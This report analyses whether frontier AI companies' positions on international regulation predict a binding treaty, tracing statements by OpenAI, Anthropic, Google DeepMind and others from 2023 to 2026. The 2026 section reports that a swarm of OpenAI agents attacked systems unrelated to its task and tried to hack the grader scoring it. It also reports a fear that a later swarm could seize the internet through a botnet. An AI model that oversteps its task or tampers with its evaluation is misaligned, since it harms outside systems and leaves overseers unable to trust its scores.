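# Frontier AI companies' positions on international regulation as a predictor of an international agreement

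## What it would mean for company positions to predict a treaty

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI and the leading Chinese laboratories. Since 2023, the heads of some of these companies have asked governments, on and off, for international rules on their technology. If changes in what the companies say and do tend to come before governments agree on such rules, those changes could help predict a treaty. Whether such changes do come first is an open question, and much of the evidence comes from older industries.

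The ozone treaty makes the idea plausible. In 1974 scientists proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and air conditioners, might destroy ozone in the stratosphere. DuPont, the largest producer, came out in favor of international limits in 1986. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a global agreement to phase out such chemicals, in 1987, and it entered into force in 1989, as *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) recounts. In September 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the UN Security Council for safeguards on AI, and Amodei asked for "common standards". At the same meeting, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed any new global governance structure, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). The United States is the state where both companies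 are based and whose consent matters most.

### Cause, prediction and response

A leading indicator is something observable that tends to change before the event one wants to predict. If company positions are a leading indicator of a treaty, company support tends to come first, for whatever reason. This is a predictive claim. The stronger, causal claim is that company support brings the agreement about, and that without it governments would have agreed later or not at all. The response claim is that governments influence companies, which come to support rules because they expect governments to adopt them.

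*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) credits the success of the Montreal Protocol on ozone to clear scientific consensus, identifiable alternative technologies, and economic arrangements that included technology transfer and financial help for developing countries. The consensus and the alternatives could have moved DuPont and the governments separately. If so, DuPont's change of position would have been a good predictor of the treaty without helping to cause it.

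A campaigner who thinks company positions influence governments should try to persuade companies, while one who thinks companies are responding to governments should go to governments directly. The distinction matters less to a forecaster. Companies pay people to find out what officials are planning, so a company's sudden change of position may reveal something outsiders cannot yet see, even if the company is only adapting. But if the government has already announced its plans, the change adds no information. Company positions are therefore useful to a forecaster only if they improve a forecast that already accounts for what governments say and do.

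### Scoring a warning sign

Economists who look for early signs of currency crises have a method for this. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, in *Leading indicators of currency crises*, treated an indicator as a warning when it crossed a threshold, and asked whether a crisis followed within 24 months. Edison (2000), in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, a Federal Reserve paper, extended their work to 28 countries, sorting the months into four boxes. With treaties in place of crises, the boxes look like this:

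| | A binding agreement follows in time | No agreement follows in time |
|---|---|---|
| Companies move towards international rules | A: good signal | B: false alarm |
| Companies do not move | C: missed event | D: correct silence |

The likelihood ratio measures how much more often a sign appears when the event follows than when it does not. In terms of the boxes it is A/(A+C) divided by B/(B+D). (Edison's "noise-to-signal ratio" is the same fraction upside down.) Its use is in updating a forecast:

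posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are a probability divided by one minus that probability, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25. *Likelihood ratios* (Parikh, Parikh and colleagues, 2009) gives an example using the most common form of glaucoma, which affects about 2.5% of south Indians over 40. A scan that catches 60% of cases and wrongly flags 3% of healthy people has a likelihood ratio of 20, meaning that a positive result multiplies a patient's odds by 20. The odds rise from about 0.026 to 0.51, or a probability of roughly one in three. (The paper rounds the starting odds up to 0.03 and gets 38%.) A rare condition can therefore remain less likely than not even after a positive result on an excellent test. The same could apply when company positions are used to predict a treaty with inspectors, because such treaties are rare.

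Parikh and colleagues regard a likelihood ratio above 10 as large, 5 to 10 as moderate, 2 to 5 as small and anything below 2 as minimal. Edison had 91 crises to learn from, and the best indicator, the deviation of the real exchange rate from its trend, had a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.26. That makes its likelihood ratio a little under 4, which is small by this medical standard. If the chance of a binding AI agreement in the next five years were 5%, a figure chosen only for illustration, a sign with a likelihood ratio of 4 would raise it to about 17%.

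An indicator can also have a good ratio and still miss many events. When Edison ranked the indicators by the share of crises each had flagged at least once, the real exchange rate came 15th. It had given long runs of correct warnings before several crises and none before many others.

Lead time, the interval between the change in the indicator and the event, needs a limit chosen in advance. Edison admits that the 24-month window was somewhat arbitrary. It may be too short for treaties. Thirteen years passed between the CFC hypothesis and the signing of the Montreal Protocol, which took effect two years later. A window can also be too long, because almost any statement comes before some agreement if one waits long enough.

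Whether a shift in position counts as a change also depends on the company's own past. Edison set each country's threshold by that country's history, so a 25% loss of foreign reserves was a warning in Korea and Thailand but not in Mexico. By the same logic, a company gives little new information by repeating a long-standing request for international inspection, but a good deal by ending years of opposition to it.

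Evidence is scarcest for the right-hand column of the table. Edison noted that a country usually had to have suffered at least one crisis to enter such a study, but thought the resulting bias was small in a large and varied sample. No such sample exists for treaties. Historians write about the agreements that states signed and the changes in industry position that came before them, but much less about the times when an industry asked for rules and no agreement followed. Without those cases, nobody can calculate B/(B+D), the denominator of the likelihood ratio.

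### What counts as an agreement

The event to be predicted is a binding agreement, which creates legal duties for the states that join it. Governments also issue non-binding declarations, which commit them politically, and back technical standards, which companies follow because customers or partners expect it. Both are worth recording as lesser outcomes when they follow a change in company positions. They are much more common than treaties, so counting them as successful predictions would make almost any indicator seem accurate.

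Specialists disagree about whether to aim for a treaty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of the proposals, found that people who want thresholds and regulations for AI mostly want treaties to enforce them. Others prefer to coordinate through existing institutions because they think states will not manage to ratify and implement a treaty in the short to medium term.

Legal force alone is too low a bar, however. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is legally binding, but it provides for no inspectors and leaves each state wide discretion over private companies. The relevant agreement here would restrict frontier development itself and include verification, meaning ways for the parties to check each other's compliance. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a strict version in *An International Agreement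 to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt progress towards AI far more capable than people. Their draft would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps used to train a model) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor how they are used. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times the upper limit to train, so the ban would already cover models of that scale. Scher and colleagues treat the participation of the United States and China as essential, and estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They also say that the political will for such an agreement does not yet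 exist.

Altman has more than once named the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. The IAEA is an autonomous organisation within the UN system that checks whether states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 expanded its mandate. States sign safeguards agreements with it and admit its inspectors. The IAEA reports that in 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites. It can verify only what it has access to, and by June 2026 it had gone almost a year without entering the Iranian nuclear facilities that military attacks had hit (IAEA, 2026).

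### The position scale

"Supports regulation" covers requests so different that a count of such statements would mean little. A five-step scale sorts them by what the company asks for:

1. No new rules.
2. Voluntary commitments, such as the agreements with the American and British government AI institutes that OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* lists.
3. Technical standards without legal force. In July 2026 Altman proposed a US-led international forum that would set accepted standards and give access to the technology to nations and companies that follow the rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).
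4. Binding national rules. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reported such a request to Congress in September.
5. Binding international rules with inspection, as in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which expected that the world would need "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful systems.

Every example comes from OpenAI, and its requests moved up and down the scale within 2026 alone, so giving each company a single grade could be misleading. Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported that Altman spoke in New Delhi in February of a body similar to the IAEA. The standards forum and the appeal to Congress followed within seven months. The New Delhi proposal repeated one from 2023, so it was not a new position.

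A higher step also does not always mean more regulation. OpenAI's policy agenda supports federal preemption, in which national law overrides state laws on the same matter, once a comprehensive federal framework is in place. A company that asks for binding national rules on those terms could be asking for more duties or fewer, depending on which state laws the rules would override. National rules might also make a treaty easier to reach or reduce the pressure for one.

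For these reasons each statement needs three further entries beside its step: whom the rules would bind, what an authority would enforce, and whether the company wants the rules now or "eventually". The last entry can change the step, as the 2023 essay shows. Its rules would bind any project above a threshold of capability or computing power, while companies and open-source projects well below it would need no licences or audits. An international authority would inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. The essay also suggested a cap on the yearly growth of frontier capability. This was an early form of what companies now call pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. But the essay proposed the authority only for "eventually". Companies could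 first volunteer to adopt parts of what the authority might one day require, and individual countries could act next. The essay is therefore on step five if judged by its eventual goal, but on step two if judged by what it proposed to begin with.

OpenAI's request of September 2026 reaches only step four, but it is firmer. The company urged Congress to act before adjourning, and asked for testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reporting for the most advanced systems. A request with a deadline is riskier to make insincerely, because legislators can respond by doing what the company asked.

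### Why companies might matter to a treaty at all

Companies do not sign treaties, so the link between their positions and a treaty needs an explanation. Part of the explanation is that negotiators would need technical knowledge to decide which systems a treaty covers, what a safety test must show and what would count as cheating, and many of the people with that knowledge work for frontier developers.

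The developers are also the companies that inspectors would visit. Scher and colleagues consider verification practical because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, most of which are in data centres that companies run. Companies can try out inspection methods before any treaty exists, as OpenAI suggested in 2023, or they can resist inspection by disputing the scope of every visit and claiming trade secrets.

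Company positions could also predict a treaty because companies influence their home governments. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence cited in public comments on American AI rules, notes that industry has an "enormous advantage" over other commenters in reaching policymakers through the media, lobbying and congressional testimony. That finding concerns domestic rules, but the same lobbyists have access to the Senate, which must approve a formal US treaty by a two-thirds vote.

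Companies have often used that access against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes companies offering the US government voluntary cooperation in return for regulatory relief, and citing rivalry with China to justify the bargain. Mark Zuckerberg's talking points for a 2018 Senate hearing already included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Officials who have heard that argument for years may go on believing it after the companies change their minds. Companies might then be able to block a treaty but not bring one about. If so, company support would be an indicator that misses few treaties but gives many false alarms, because companies would often support a treaty that governments never agree to.

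## Company statements from 2023 to 2025: from an international inspectorate to the race with China

In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the US Senate for regulation. Senator Richard Durbin could not recall large companies ever coming to Congress to "plead with us to regulate them". In May 2025 Altman asked a different Senate committee for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) described the second appearance as "worlds away" from the first.

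OpenAI broadly moved from wanting an international inspectorate in 2023 to dropping the idea by 2025 in favour of a race with China. Google DeepMind fits this pattern poorly, and Anthropic hardly fits it at all.

### What the companies asked for in 2023

In 2023 Altman mainly asked for domestic regulation. In the U.S. Senate's transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, he agrees with Senator Lindsey Graham that an agency should license powerful models and be able to revoke licences. This is step four on the position scale, binding national rules. International regulation came up only because Durbin asked what an American agency could do about systems built abroad. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside Altman, had already suggested an international agency, and Altman supported the idea. He said the United States should act first, but "to be effective, we do need something global",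 and he cited the IAEA as a precedent. He thought it could work because few companies make the necessary chips and the United States has power over the companies involved.

Senator Graham then objected that no world organisation would get this right without dealing with China. Altman answered that it did not "necessarily have to be a world organization", as long as there were standards or controls that "do have global effect". His earlier answer in the same hearing points towards step five, binding international rules with inspection, while this later one is compatible with American rules that other countries have to follow.

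Six days later, OpenAI published an essay on superintelligence by Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. It proposed an authority that would "eventually" inspect projects above a capability or computing threshold, the firmest request for an inspectorate that any of the companies made that year. OpenAI suggested tracking computing power and energy use to make enforcement practical, and said the agency should focus on existential risk and leave individual countries to decide matters such as what an AI may say. The three founders gave the danger of the technology itself as their reason and did not mention China. They also argued against trying to stop superintelligence altogether, because that would take "something like a global surveillance regime" and might fail even then.

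António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, soon backed the idea of an IAEA for AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). In June Altman said that "the stakes for global cooperation have never been higher", and Bloomberg reported that he had called on China to help shape safety guidelines. Days later Cain (2023), a journalist who has written about Chinese surveillance, told a Senate panel that Altman's call to China was "curious and mind-boggling", given what the Chinese government was already doing with AI. Within a month of the first proposal, Altman had learned that including China would lose him support in Congress.

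In an October 2023 interview with the Guardian, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed starting with a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research for governments. Next would come an equivalent of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, for AI safety research, and perhaps one day a body like the IAEA to audit systems. In July, his company had published *Exploring institutions for global AI governance* (Ho, 2023), which introduced a white paper on what international bodies might do about advanced AI. Because the white paper was a study of options, it is evidence that people inside the company took the question seriously, but it should not be counted as a request for such bodies.

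The same caution applies to Microsoft. Its president, Brad Smith, set out the company's programme in May in *Governing AI* (Smith, 2023). GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?* summarised it as including "safety brakes" for AI that controls critical infrastructure, and licensing for powerful foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products rest. That is step four again. Smith took the case to Brussels in June, in *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* (Smith, 2023). Microsoft later published *Global Governance*, a long volume with chapters on the IAEA, CERN, the climate panel and the bodies that coordinate financial regulation. Including a chapter on the IAEA does not amount to calling for an AI inspectorate.

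Anthropic fits the shift from an international inspectorate to the race with China least well, because the measures its CEO proposed to the Senate in July 2023 were already all domestic. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, asked for tighter control of the AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to the security of finished models. He also asked for mandatory safety tests, both at checkpoints during training and before release, and more money for the science of testing. He proposed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US measurement agency, as overseer. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the two computer scientists testifying with him, supported international measures. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-108*, Bengio wanted safety rules agreed with China "as the first interlocutor", and Russell supported an international coordinating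 body.

Amodei warned that strict tests might slow AI development substantially, but said that "this may be a necessary outcome". He already tied regulation to national advantage. He argued that control of the supply chain would give America "breathing room to impose rigorous standards on our own companies" without losing its lead, and that giving up the technology would hand it to "adversaries who do not share our values". His written text did not name China, but eighteen months before DeepSeek became famous, it outlined the argument he would make about China in 2025.

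Meta's position differed from the other companies' from the start. Mark Zuckerberg did not sign the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed in May 2023, though Meta joined six other companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in the voluntary commitments (step two) that the White House announced that July. Meta mainly advocated the open release of models, which is hard to reconcile with any kind of licensing. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to the company about LLaMA, a model that leaked soon after its first release.

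### How competition with China entered the argument

Altman changed his public emphasis in July 2024, in a Washington Post article on who would control the future of AI. He presented a choice between a democratic version of the technology, led by the United States and its allies, and an authoritarian one. He asked for better security at AI companies, more data centres and power plants, and clearer rules on exporting chips and investing abroad. He mentioned his earlier proposal for something like the IAEA only briefly, as one possible model. The others were a network linking the national AI safety institutes and a body resembling ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet addresses, neither of which would need inspectors. The proposed membership also narrowed, from any state with a project above the threshold to a coalition of like-minded countries.

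Amodei set out his version in the October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly and deny its adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment. It would then offer the benefits of AI to a growing number of countries in exchange for their support. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, he wrote that export controls on advanced chips had become "even more existentially important than they were a week ago".

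He explained his reasoning to ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology. If two countries are neck and neck, he argued, neither will slow down, because the technology has too much economic and military value. But a country that is two years ahead can spend six months making its systems safe and still be in front. Going faster would also create a lead, but would leave less time for care, whereas export controls create one by holding the other side back. A single law can bind every company within the United States, but he saw no such law between the United States and China, only "Hobbesian international anarchy". He accepted as "absolutely correct" the argument, often used against American bills, that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down. In his view, a lead over China would let the United States regulate its own companies without falling behind.

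The plan's weak point is that nothing obliges the leader to spend its lead on safety. Amodei conceded that the plan might prove futile. Holding China back also gives it a reason to distrust any treaty the leader later proposes, and a treaty on frontier AI would be of little use without China. Amodei was "relatively skeptical" of cooperation with China but thought governments should try it, and guessed that treaties might make things 10% safer. In March, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said DeepSeek worried him because a Chinese company had for the first time matched the engineering innovations of the American leaders. He thought this strengthened the case for export controls. The cost of a given level of capability was falling about fourfold a year, so an adversary with a billion dollars' worth of chips would get a much better model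 than before.

The Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025 took place between those two conversations. It followed the 2023 meeting at Bletchley Park in England, where governments had concentrated on the risks of advanced AI. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, described a turn to "boosterism" and "deep fractures" in international governance. Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed a statement calling for closer coordination on AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign, and Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

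Company leaders reacted differently to the AI Action Summit. Google published its chief executive's speech under the title "A golden age of innovation" (Pichai (2025), in *The AI Action Summit*). Hassabis, who works for the same parent company, was gloomier. He said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) that rules work only when most nations agree to them, and that declining cooperation on climate "doesn't bode well". He had no specific plan for getting governments to cooperate. Amodei issued a statement calling the summit a missed opportunity. He wanted the next one to deal faster with security risks and wanted democracies to lead in AI, and evidently saw no conflict between the two.

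In March 2025 the companies sent the new administration their proposals for a US AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned that China aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and asked the government to protect companies from state laws if they cooperated voluntarily with federal authorities. This matches step two in its treatment of companies at home. Google also wanted federal law to override state laws, and internationally it favoured technical standards developed with friendly countries, which matches step three. Anthropic asked for government testing of models for national security risks and for tighter chip controls, including agreements with other governments to prevent smuggling. None of the three proposals included an international inspectorate.

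At a Senate hearing in May, Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman what a European-style system of prior approval would do to America's chances in the race, and Altman said it would be disastrous. Two years earlier, Altman had told Graham that an agency should license models like his. This is the clearest reversal in the record, though it concerns national rules.

By the end of 2025, Anthropic had gone furthest in naming China as the adversary. In December, Chhabra (2025) told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on the company's behalf that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. He also said that AI companies should put American national security first.

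### What changed, company by company

| Company | 2023 | 2024–2025 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Step four now, step five "eventually" | Coalition of democracies; voluntary cooperation at home | Request and reason |
| Google DeepMind (Hassabis) | International bodies in stages, inspection last | Still wants international rules, but expects little from governments | Expected timing |
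| Google | Voluntary commitments | Technical standards with friendly countries, step three | Little, though with more stress on innovation |
| Anthropic | Step four, with the US lead protected | Testing, plus tighter chip controls | Emphasis, and openness about China |
| Microsoft | Step four, licensing of powerful models | Study of existing international bodies | No clear change in its international request |
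| Meta | Step two, open release of models | Open release as a way to keep America ahead | Reason |

The source for Meta's last entry is an open letter Zuckerberg published in July 2024. He argued that keeping American models closed would not stop China from getting them, because it could steal them, and that an open ecosystem would serve the United States and its allies better.

Hassabis has been the most consistent of the group. In The Star's *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation 'difficult'* (2025), he called some form of international cooperation the most important thing and said it was "looking quite difficult in today's geopolitical context". At Davos in January 2026 he said an international CERN for AI "was always my dream", according to New Savanna (2026), a blog quoting a newsletter. Counting him among the companies abandoning international rules would confuse his opinion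 of governments with his own preference. His pessimism is still informative, because someone who talks to ministers regularly may know how little they are prepared to sign. But the refusals in Paris were already public by June 2025, so his pessimism added little to what forecasters could know.

If the 2023 statements are scored as a warning sign of a treaty, they were a false alarm, because no binding agreement restricting frontier development followed within 24 months, or by the end of 2025. But they were fairly weak evidence. Only one company had asked for the full inspectorate, and it said "eventually" without giving a date. A forecaster who took that into account would have raised the odds of a treaty only slightly.

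### Why the statements changed

Altman's Washington Post article appeared six months before DeepSeek released R1 and more than three months before the presidential election of November 2024. The shock of R1 therefore cannot have started the change in OpenAI's position. Nor can the new administration, unless OpenAI was preparing for a possible change of government, which is quite plausible for a company with a Washington office. R1 is an even less likely explanation for Amodei's position, because he had already argued for protecting the American lead in 2023. He also told ChinaTalk that Anthropic had regarded DeepSeek as probably the most capable Chinese developer for over a year. After R1, people were suddenly more interested in his argument.

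The change of administration helps explain the companies' later statements. In 2023 the senators mostly asked about safety. In 2025 Cruz asked about winning a race, the Vice President had just attacked regulation abroad, and the White House was inviting proposals for a plan to keep America ahead. Government policy had already been moving this way. Washington restricted chip exports to China in 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023, before Altman or Amodei had made export controls a central public theme. On export controls, the companies seem to have followed the government more than they led it, which supports the response claim. If so, a forecaster could have learned most of what was in the 2025 statements from earlier government policy.

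Commercial interest is harder to test, and helps little in choosing between the other explanations, because it can explain the companies' positions in both 2023 and 2025. In 2023 critics could say that licences would protect the companies already able to afford them. Marcus told the Senate that global coordination would spare companies from training a separate model for every country. In 2025 the same companies had larger businesses to protect from delay, and export controls would restrict a competitor. Amodei described DeepSeek as a new competitor and said that a rival's strength mattered far more than whether its models were open.

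Statements are better evidence when the speaker gives something up by making them. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies majority-owned by Chinese entities from using its models, wherever they operated. It gave up customers by doing this, which suggests the national security argument was more than a way to hamper rivals. The decision is not proof, because it could also win favour with the US government, which is a customer too.

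Altman may have sincerely changed his position because he learned something, but this is hard to check because his 2024 article did not explain what had become wrong with the IAEA model. Amodei gave more to check. He told ChinaTalk that he had long thought it important to keep the United States ahead and that this was "the first time I'm talking about it". The 2023 testimony supports the first claim and contradicts the second. He also said that a "truly convincing demonstration" that AI was an imminent danger to civilisation might change his mind about cooperation with China, and that he expected to learn a lot about that over the next year to year and a half.

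A condition stated in advance is the most useful evidence in this record for judging motive, because others can later check whether it was met before the position changed. Amodei's year and a half ended in about August 2026. By July, he and Hassabis were both calling for binding US regulation, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). In September, Amodei asked the Security Council for common standards.

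## Company statements in 2026: the return of calls for international coordination

In early 2025 Amodei said that a convincing demonstration of danger might change his mind about cooperating with China. In September 2026, after a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems, he called on the whole industry to slow down. Altman backed a slower pace within days. Both men then went to the UN Security Council and asked for shared standards, which is much less than the inspectorate OpenAI described in 2023. Over the year both companies' requests for national law became firmer, while Anthropic's international requests did not and OpenAI's became weaker.

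### From New Delhi to the summer plans

Altman raised the IAEA again at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February. He said he expected that the world "may need something like the IAEA" to coordinate AI and respond quickly as circumstances changed, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation* (2026). He said regulation in general was needed "urgently", but gave no date for the international body.

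Governments at the summit had other interests. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) described the agenda as shifting from safety to spreading AI and using it for development. The United States endorsed the summit's declaration, which Brookings took as a sign that Washington might accept voluntary cooperation while still opposing formal global governance. By March, then, it was already clear that the US government was unlikely to support an inspectorate.

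On 4 June Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, a report that warned of recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems design and build their own successors with little human help. Scientific American quoted the company's view that the world would benefit from "the option to slow or temporarily pause" such work. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does*, Anthropic would use that option only if other frontier developers did the same under conditions that everyone could verify.

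Four days later OpenAI published its own plan, *Built for broad benefit*, in which Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) wrote that there should "ultimately" be an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI efforts. One of its goals would be to let the world slow frontier development when necessary so that safety work could keep up. But the plan included none of the inspection and enforcement powers that OpenAI had proposed in 2023. It also listed building an automated AI researcher as one of the company's three main goals, which The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* described as in tension with the idea of slowing down.

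Amodei asked for much more at home. Anthropic had supported transparency laws in 2025 because it thought regulators could not yet tell which safety tests would matter. In June, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the risks had now arrived, citing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview as the main evidence. He compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed that independent testers examine every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a release, but only if one of these risks was unacceptable, and Amodei wanted protection against political favouritism in these decisions.

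Amodei's international plan included no comparable authority. He returned to his 2024 idea of a coalition of democracies that would deny chips to its adversaries. Members would coordinate their safety rules so that companies faced compatible standards, but each nation would keep "full authority over its own affairs". He hoped the whole world would eventually join. He also thought the most powerful systems might soon be less like aircraft and more like nuclear material that could be made into weapons, and that this might justify tougher measures, but he did not want to design them yet.

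Amodei called for the power to block releases, which Altman's July proposal for a US-led standards forum did not include. Axios reported the same month that Hassabis wanted both a US-led global watchdog and binding American rules.

Employees also called for restraint. In July, 1,134 staff at frontier developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*, whose name Amodei borrowed two months later. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) lists the petition among the year's earlier calls. It may therefore have been an earlier sign than the chief executives' September statements, although Anthropic had asked for the option to slow down in June. Staff can also put pressure on a chief executive whatever governments are planning, so a change that starts with them is less likely to be a response to officials.

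### Why Amodei called for slower progress

In September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI.

The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. As Amodei described it, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the "grader" that scored its performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He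 said that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier developer should act as if this one had happened to it.

OpenAI drew a narrower lesson. It described the incident as a preview of the risks of careless recursive self-improvement, but said self-improvement had not directly caused it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*).

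The incident is the obvious candidate for the "truly convincing demonstration" that Amodei described in 2025, though he did not call it that. It mainly changed his view of how fast to develop AI, not his view of cooperation with China. He thought pausing had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones, but he now believed that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

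His plan had three parts:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each developer would give outside experts, such as the evaluation group METR, the kind of access its employees have. They would check safety practices, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately, and he asked governments to require the same of other frontier developers.
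- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei said that some of this would need government support because it was legally difficult. Competitors that agree to slow down together risk breaking antitrust law.
- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies would "attempt to coordinate" with authoritarian governments, as far as that was possible, while taking the problem of verification seriously.

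The plan begins with a promise Anthropic could keep alone and becomes less definite as it widens, ending with an effort that other governments might refuse to join. It does address a weakness in Amodei's 2025 argument, under which nothing obliged a country with a lead over China to use that lead for safety. Limits agreed among democracies would create that obligation. Outside evaluators could also make a later treaty easier to verify, because they would test inspection methods before any state had to accept them.

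Altman soon supported slower development but stressed that he did not want to halt it. This put him at odds with President Trump, who had rejected a broad slowdown because he thought America must keep its lead over China, according to Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’* (2026). The companies' statements had mostly followed government policy in 2025, but now they contradicted it on the speed of development, so forecasters could learn something from them that they could not learn from the policy alone.

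The first joint project to emerge was a standards body that needed no government involvement. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working on the body with Anthropic and Google. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) described it as self-regulatory, modelled on the American regulator that oversees brokers and investment firms. This is step two on the position scale, voluntary commitments.

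### What OpenAI asked of Congress and of other countries

OpenAI made its request to Congress on 9 September, in an article by its head of global affairs. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that AI-accelerated development demanded "more than voluntary commitments". OpenAI would support state laws until Congress acted, and it endorsed four more California bills, including some it had previously declined to support. This reversed its position of March 2025, when it had asked the federal government to protect developers from state laws. Lehane hoped the states would converge on common safeguards that Congress could later adopt nationally.

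It is less clear whether OpenAI wanted the government to be able to stop a release. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists "pre-deployment evaluation gates" among the company's requests. In the article by Lehane, the only such gate is one OpenAI had introduced for its own model, Astra, before wider use inside the company. Lehane asks for testing and independent assessment, but does not say that a government could block a model because of a bad result. Amodei had asked for governments to have that power in June.

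Internationally, Lehane asked for "compatible international approaches" to measuring capabilities, keeping human control and deciding when development should slow or stop. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* gave the details on 21 September and called on the United States to lead other countries in setting standards for frontier models. OpenAI wrote that these standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", as Constantin reported, and that national governments would decide whether and how to put them into law.

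Unlike the inspectorate proposed in 2023, the new proposal would work through the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, industry bodies and a network of AI safety institutes in ten other countries, not including China. The standards would cover how much AI research companies have automated, which automated processes should trigger human review, and how companies classify and report incidents. OpenAI now pointed to aviation and financial stability, where countries share technical standards and keep their national authority, instead of nuclear inspection.

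OpenAI still accepted that companies might have to stop. Lehane wrote that safety should come first if developers could not meet safety standards without slowing down. But a government could adopt all the September standards as guidance, leaving nobody with the legal power to make a company slow down.

OpenAI's explanation was that national rules had to come first. It argued in *Keeping America out in front on AI* that leadership in international standards needed "a strong national foundation". Altman had told the Senate in 2023 that the United States should act first. If the companies mean this, a stalled federal law would also delay their calls for international coordination, and a forecaster would learn more from watching Congress than from what the companies say about coordination.

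### The Security Council and the American response

OpenAI timed its standards proposal carefully. *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* (Curi, 2026) reported the proposal in the context of talks between the United States and China. Altman addressed the Security Council two days later, on 23 September, and Xi Jinping was due at the White House the day after that. Because the governments were already talking, the proposal's timing is weak evidence that the company was leading them.

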